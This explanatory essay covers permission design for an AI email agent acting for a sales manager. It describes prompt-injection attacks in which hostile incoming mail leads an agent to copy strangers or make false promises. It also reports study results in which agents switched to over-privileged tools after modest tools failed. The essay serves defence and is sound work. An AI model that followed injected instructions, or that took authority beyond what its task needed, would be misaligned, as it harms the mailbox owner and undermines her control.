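A better language model would help most against the confused deputy. If it recognised more hostile instructions, fewer strangers could misuse the manager's permissions. But anyone who has her address can keep trying. If the model resists 999 of every 1,000 hostile messages and she receives 1,000 in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. A model that failed a tenth as often would reduce that chance to about 10%. The harm from a successful attempt would still depend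 on what the token permits.

A better model would also make the agent more careful with her other accounts. The agent might recognise a reset link she had not requested and leave it alone. It might stop work as soon as she withdrew its permission, though Exchange could still accept its requests for two hours. None of this helps if someone steals a copy of the token, because the thief can use the reset link and keep sending requests until Exchange refuses them.

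The Drift thefts would have succeeded with any model, because the attackers queried Salesforce directly. In the postmark-mcp case, the server added the extra recipient after the model had written the email. A good programming model might have spotted the added line if someone had asked it to review version 1.0.16 before installing it, but the agent that wrote the emails would have had no reason to review the code.

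A better model can increase the damage from stolen credentials, because people give more access to an agent that works well. If a company likes an email agent's results for 12 salespeople and extends it to 200 employees, an attacker who steals the stored tokens gets access to about 17 times as many mailboxes.

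## Applying least privilege to an agent's task

Least privilege would limit the harm from a misled agent or a stolen token, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows which permissions a task needs until the agent has planned it.

Suppose the sales manager has a customer's message open and tells the agent, "Reply to this customer and copy my colleague." The task requires sending one message, in one conversation, to two people, today. The gmail.send scope permits any number of messages to any address, with any text and attachments, until somebody revokes the grant. But a narrower fixed grant would soon block the work. If an administrator limited the agent to existing customers, it couldn't copy the colleague. If she also allowed the sales team, it still couldn't copy an outside accountant.

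In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically set up an agent with every tool its role might need for any task. Software was given overly broad access before agents, too. For example, when a user connects Zoom to Google Calendar, Zoom receives a token with broad access to the user's data, according to Cao, Meng and colleagues in *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*. They blame OAuth for giving developers no tools to request and enforce minimal access.

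*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things that least privilege has to cover: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data returns to the model, and how much authority a second agent receives. For the reply to the customer, the arguments matter most because they include the recipients and the text.

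### Limits on recipients, volume and attachments

A company can put a program between the model and the mail service to inspect every call and refuse any that breaks a rule. The program might let the agent write only to the customer and to colleagues on a list, limit it to ten messages an hour, and block all attachments.

Exchange's RBAC for Applications limits which mailboxes an agent can send from, but not whom it can write to. Agent frameworks may not restrict recipients either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of such frameworks, found that they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call by default.

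A recipient rule is easy to get slightly wrong. It has to cover blind copies and every member of a mailing list. It should compare whole addresses, because a test for the text "example.com" would also accept example.com.attacker.example. A sender can also specify a reply address that differs from the one he wrote from, so "Reply to this customer" could send the answer to an address the manager has never seen. The program should hold the message for her whenever the two addresses differ.

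A volume limit restricts how many bad messages an agent can send, though it doesn't prevent the first. The runaway agent described earlier could send 720 messages in the two hours before Exchange stopped accepting its requests, but with a limit of ten an hour it could send only 20. The program should count attempts instead of confirmed deliveries because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a lost acknowledgement can leave delivery uncertain and a retry may repeat the operation. It should also refuse to send a second reply to the same message.

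A rule that blocks attachments doesn't stop the agent from copying figures from a file into the text of its message. The program therefore also has to limit what the agent can read, in this case to this customer's conversation and quotation.

### A broker that holds the token

An agent that has the token can bypass all these checks by calling the mail service directly. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the token and making the calls itself. The agent submits a request to send a reply, and the broker checks the request, sends the message, and returns only the result.

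A broker can also tie a person's approval to one exact call. In SUDP, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and the program holding the credentials carries out only an operation that matches it. A hijacked agent therefore can't show the user one message and send another.

Keeping a credential out of an agent's context prevents it from being stolen from there, but a hijacked agent can still ask the broker that holds it to use it. Noyan's claim that "a credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused" is therefore too strong. The broker also needs guarding as carefully as any other token store.

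### Macaroons and capabilities

Sometimes the agent has to pass authority on, as when the assistant engages the translation agent. A macaroon is a token with conditions attached, called caveats, and a service accepts it only if every caveat is true. The issuer starts from a secret key K, and each new caveat produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "conversation = 4471")

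s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires = 18:00")

HMAC turns a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The assistant gives the translation agent the caveats and the signature s₂. The agent can compute s₃ from s₂ to add another caveat, but it can't remove the expiry time, because that would require s₁. The issuer knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check the final signature.

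Sharma and colleagues object that caveats are concrete constraints, so they don't suit a value that depends on a later calculation. A macaroon can also be valid even if the scopes chosen at the start were too broad. In CAPMAS, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, that choice depends on how well the scopes match the meaning of the task, and the macaroon only prevents anyone further along from widening them.

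*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that makes similar use of capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. CapScope limits the agent's authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so hostile text in the repository can't raise the limit. Sub-agents must derive their authority from within the same limit. The drawback is that the limit can't reflect anything the agent learns during the task, such as which colleague handles the customer's account.

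### PAuth on the customer's reply

In March 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed PAuth, a system that derives the permission from the task itself. The manager's sentence is too vague for PAuth, so the agent first has to expand it, perhaps to: "Reply to buyer@customer.example in conversation 4471 with the text 'Your discount runs until 30 June.' Copy his service contact from the company directory."

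1. The agent highlights the values it has filled in. The manager reads the expanded task and signs it, after which the agent can't alter it.
2. The mail server and the directory server both receive the signed task. On each server, a language model translates it into a short program in a restricted language. This model has no access to email or web pages, so a stranger's message can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to the part that determines the server's own call, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. The mail server's slice might look like this:

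```
let contact = directory.service_contact("buyer@customer.example")
mail.reply("4471",
    to   = "buyer@customer.example",
    cc   = contact.email,
    text = "Your discount runs until 30 June.")
```

4. The agent asks the directory for the contact. The directory returns the address in a signed envelope, which records both the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent calls the mail server and attaches the envelope. The mail server verifies the directory's signature, works out what each argument should be, and compares the results with the call.
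6. If everything matches, the reply goes out. If a hostile message has led the agent to copy a stranger instead, the server asks the manager whether she wants to copy that address.

Email is difficult for PAuth because of the text of the reply. PAuth treats anything a language model produces during the task as a value that nothing can match, so it sends the call to the user for review. If the manager had signed only "Reply to this customer", the mail server would have had to show her the finished message. If the task already contains the text, she read it before signing. She reviews every reply in both cases, which is close to a draft-only permission with a better check on the recipients. PAuth saves more work with payments, where the amount can be calculated from a signed balance.

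Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for studying prompt injection. Seventy-one tasks ran without a question to the user as originally worded, and all 100 did after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. The researchers also made 634 calls that changed an argument, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition, and PAuth blocked them all.

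For a "blocked" call, the server would have asked the user for approval, but the test included no users who might have given it. Sharma and colleagues also call their tasks favourable, because most are unambiguous and every necessary tool is available. All 634 calls came after the user had submitted a correct task. An attacker who gets a false address into the expanded task, for example through an email the agent reads while preparing it, needs only the manager's signature. PAuth relies on her to review every task carefully, but the approval experiments described earlier make it doubtful that she would.

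The model costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on each server. Every server also receives the full text of the task, including parts that concern other companies. A service that hasn't adopted PAuth can sit behind a trusted proxy, a broker that holds the OAuth tokens and makes the checks using rules taken from the task. A company could use this setup with Gmail without any change by Google, but the setup's safety would depend on the proxy.

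### Progent's changing policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions change while it works. A Progent policy lists the permitted tools and arguments, and the system blocks any other call. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes new ones as results arrive.

The first policy might let the agent read the conversation, look up the colleague, and reply to the customer with any address in the copy field. Once the directory returned the colleague's address, the policy would allow only that address in the field. Until then, a hostile instruction in the customer's message could still make the agent add another recipient.

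A hostile email might also influence the model that proposes the policies. Progent therefore gives each proposal to a solver, a program that can prove whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. A proposal that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but somebody has to approve one that adds any. A proposal that drops one recipient and adds another has to count as an addition, because it permits a new call.

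On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, a second set of simulated attacks, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results come from a setting that automatically approves every addition to the policy, which Shi and colleagues treat as the worst case. When a person reviewed the first policy and each addition on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

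The size of the improvement depends on the agent's model. The 39.9% figure is for GPT-4o, an old model. Only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent and 0.5% with it, which is still a relative reduction of more than 90%.

Progent's rules do little to limit what an allowed message contains. In the example, the text field accepts anything, so the agent could promise the customer a discount. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls. It adds that people make mistakes in policies they write by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax the rules. The solver prevents this last problem only if whoever receives the question refuses.

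### MiniScope's choice among existing scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed *MiniScope* to confine an agent without relying on handwritten policies or a language model. MiniScope reconstructs which OAuth scopes contain which others. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it then uses an integer program, which optimises over whole numbers, to find the permissions that score lowest under a cost model. Zhou and Zhang add that these permissions cover the agent's proposed plan and that an intermediary keeps the reusable credentials.

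This could give the agent gmail.send instead of the broader gmail.modify. But Gmail has no scope that only allows sending to two named people.

A task may also have no single smallest permission. Suppose the manager asks the agent to show her a draft she saved yesterday. Either gmail.readonly or gmail.compose would be enough. gmail.readonly exposes the whole mailbox but can't send, while gmail.compose exposes only drafts but can send. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on whether she worries more about the agent leaking her mail or sending false promises. *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its optimum is unique. The cost model will select one permission, but the result depends on the costs someone assigned.

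| System | Attacks tested | Result | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | 634 altered calls | All led to a question for the user | 71 of 100 tasks ran without a question, or 100 after rewriting |
| Progent on AgentDojo | Prompt injections against an agent | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many tasks completed; 6% of policy updates needed approval |
| Progent on ASB | Prompt injections against an agent | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many tasks completed |

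These results don't show which system is safer, because PAuth's test used bad calls that the researchers made themselves, while Progent's counted how often an attack led an agent to make one. Neither test measures how often an agent sends a wrong answer to the right customer.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed charging the agent for authority. It would hold a small baseline at no cost and could borrow more within limits set by its owner. Every loan expires, and its cost comes out of a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

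s × Σ(h × w)

where w is the weight of each borrowed permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains.

The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. A session with one of these has s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. No session can be granted all three. An agent can't get around this by first giving up its access to the sensitive data, because everything it has held since the session began still counts.

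In a worked example, a programming agent reads code for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six and returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes. In a second example, a hijacked agent obtains access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling blocks its attempts to publish their contents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the model and do not claim an empirical result.

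An ordinary email agent would reach that ceiling on its first task because it combines all three things the rule is meant to keep apart: the customer's message is untrusted, the spring quotation is private, and the reply goes outside the company. Parkinson and colleagues allow an exception if the owner approves it each time, so the manager would have to approve each reply, as she does with drafts. Many companies will find this too strict for acknowledgements.

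### How often agents choose too much authority

Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 agents used more privilege than they needed in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three have modest privileges, and three have more privileges than the task needs. For example, the agent could change an employee's reporting line through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The modest tools produce temporary errors, such as a failed connection. An agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

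The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in 53 scenarios, and in 48 of them it did so after other tools had failed (13 after one failure and 35 after two).

The 30% figure therefore describes agents that were deliberately put in difficulty and always had tempting tools available. It doesn't measure how often agents overreach in a real mailbox. It is still a reason for a company not to give an agent a general sending tool alongside a limited reply tool, because the agent may switch to the general tool when the reply tool times out.

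Parkinson and colleagues' proposal relies partly on agents behaving differently when they can see how privileged each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using eight models and the same 544 scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes in the same format about response times had no such effect.

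On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until every modest one had failed once, even though a second attempt would have worked. When the researchers also told the agent to follow least privilege, the best result was 51.1% of scenarios completed without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither measure. That is a large gain for two changes to a prompt, but nearly half the scenarios still fell short of that standard, so the company still has to enforce the limit outside the model.

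### Who writes the rules and who widens them

With handwritten rules, Progent stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark, but the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust. In the sales manager's company, the administrator can write a rule about recipients but doesn't know which colleagues the manager copies. The administrator could leave the list of names empty for the manager, who can't write the rule, to fill in.

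When rules are derived during the task, the system also needs to limit whose text may change them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from information that grants authority. The agent can take the colleague's address from the company directory because the manager asked it to copy him. A customer who writes "please copy my accountant" also supplies an address, but he has no right to decide who receives the company's mail. His request is probably innocent, but an attacker could use the same words. The broker should hold the reply until the manager accepts the new address.

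How often these questions come up determines whether people will tolerate the rules. On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. If the manager's agent handles 40 tasks a day and each produces five updates, she would get 12 questions a day. PAuth would produce about the same number if, as in its test, 29% of her tasks were too vague. Twelve decisions are easier to make carefully than 40, but her own mail could differ considerably from either benchmark.

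Parkinson and colleagues recommend building each question from facts the credential issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because a hostile message may control the agent's explanation. The manager should see the new address and the rule it broke, not the agent's opinion that copying the accountant would be helpful.

### A permission set for the sales manager's agent

The following permission set is for a company that uses Exchange and runs its own broker. The numbers are starting points for an agent that writes about 40 messages a day.

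| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account. The broker holds its credential and records the manager as the person it acts for. |
| Mailbox | The manager's mailbox only, with Send on Behalf and without Send As. |
| Operations | Read the conversation it is answering and that customer's quotations, save drafts, and reply in the same conversation. The broker offers no tool for deleting, forwarding, inviting people to meetings or changing settings. |
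| Recipients | The address that wrote, if its message passed DMARC, and colleagues on the manager's list. Any other address turns the reply into a draft. |
| Text and attachments | The agent may send ten approved sentences without review. All other text waits as a draft, and the agent can't attach files. |
| Volume | One reply to each incoming message, ten an hour and 60 a day. |
| Expiry | Access to a conversation ends when the reply goes out, or after one day. The whole grant ends after 90 days unless the manager renews it, and on the day she leaves. |
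| Log | The manager, the agent, the task, every message the agent read, the recipients, the full text, the rule that applied, and any approval. |

Access to a conversation expires separately because the broker could check every call correctly and still leave the agent able to read hundreds of old conversations it has finished with. *CreepScope* (2026) notes that "pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties". The broker should also recheck each waiting message just before sending it, since the manager may have removed the colleague from her list in the meantime.

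With these settings, when the manager says "Reply to this customer and copy my colleague", the agent drafts a reply with both addresses filled in for the manager to read and send. A customer who returns a form gets an immediate acknowledgement. A stranger who asks for the price list doesn't get it, because the agent can't open the list while answering him. An attacker who takes control of the agent can send ten approved sentences an hour to people who have just written in, and can read their conversations and quotations, but can't extract the token.

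The manager may soon want to try tiered approval and let the agent send any reply that doesn't mention money or dates. A program could easily check for amounts, percentages and months. But it would miss the reply "Yes, it does" when a customer asks whether his spring discount still applies, and that reply makes the same promise that caused the original trouble.
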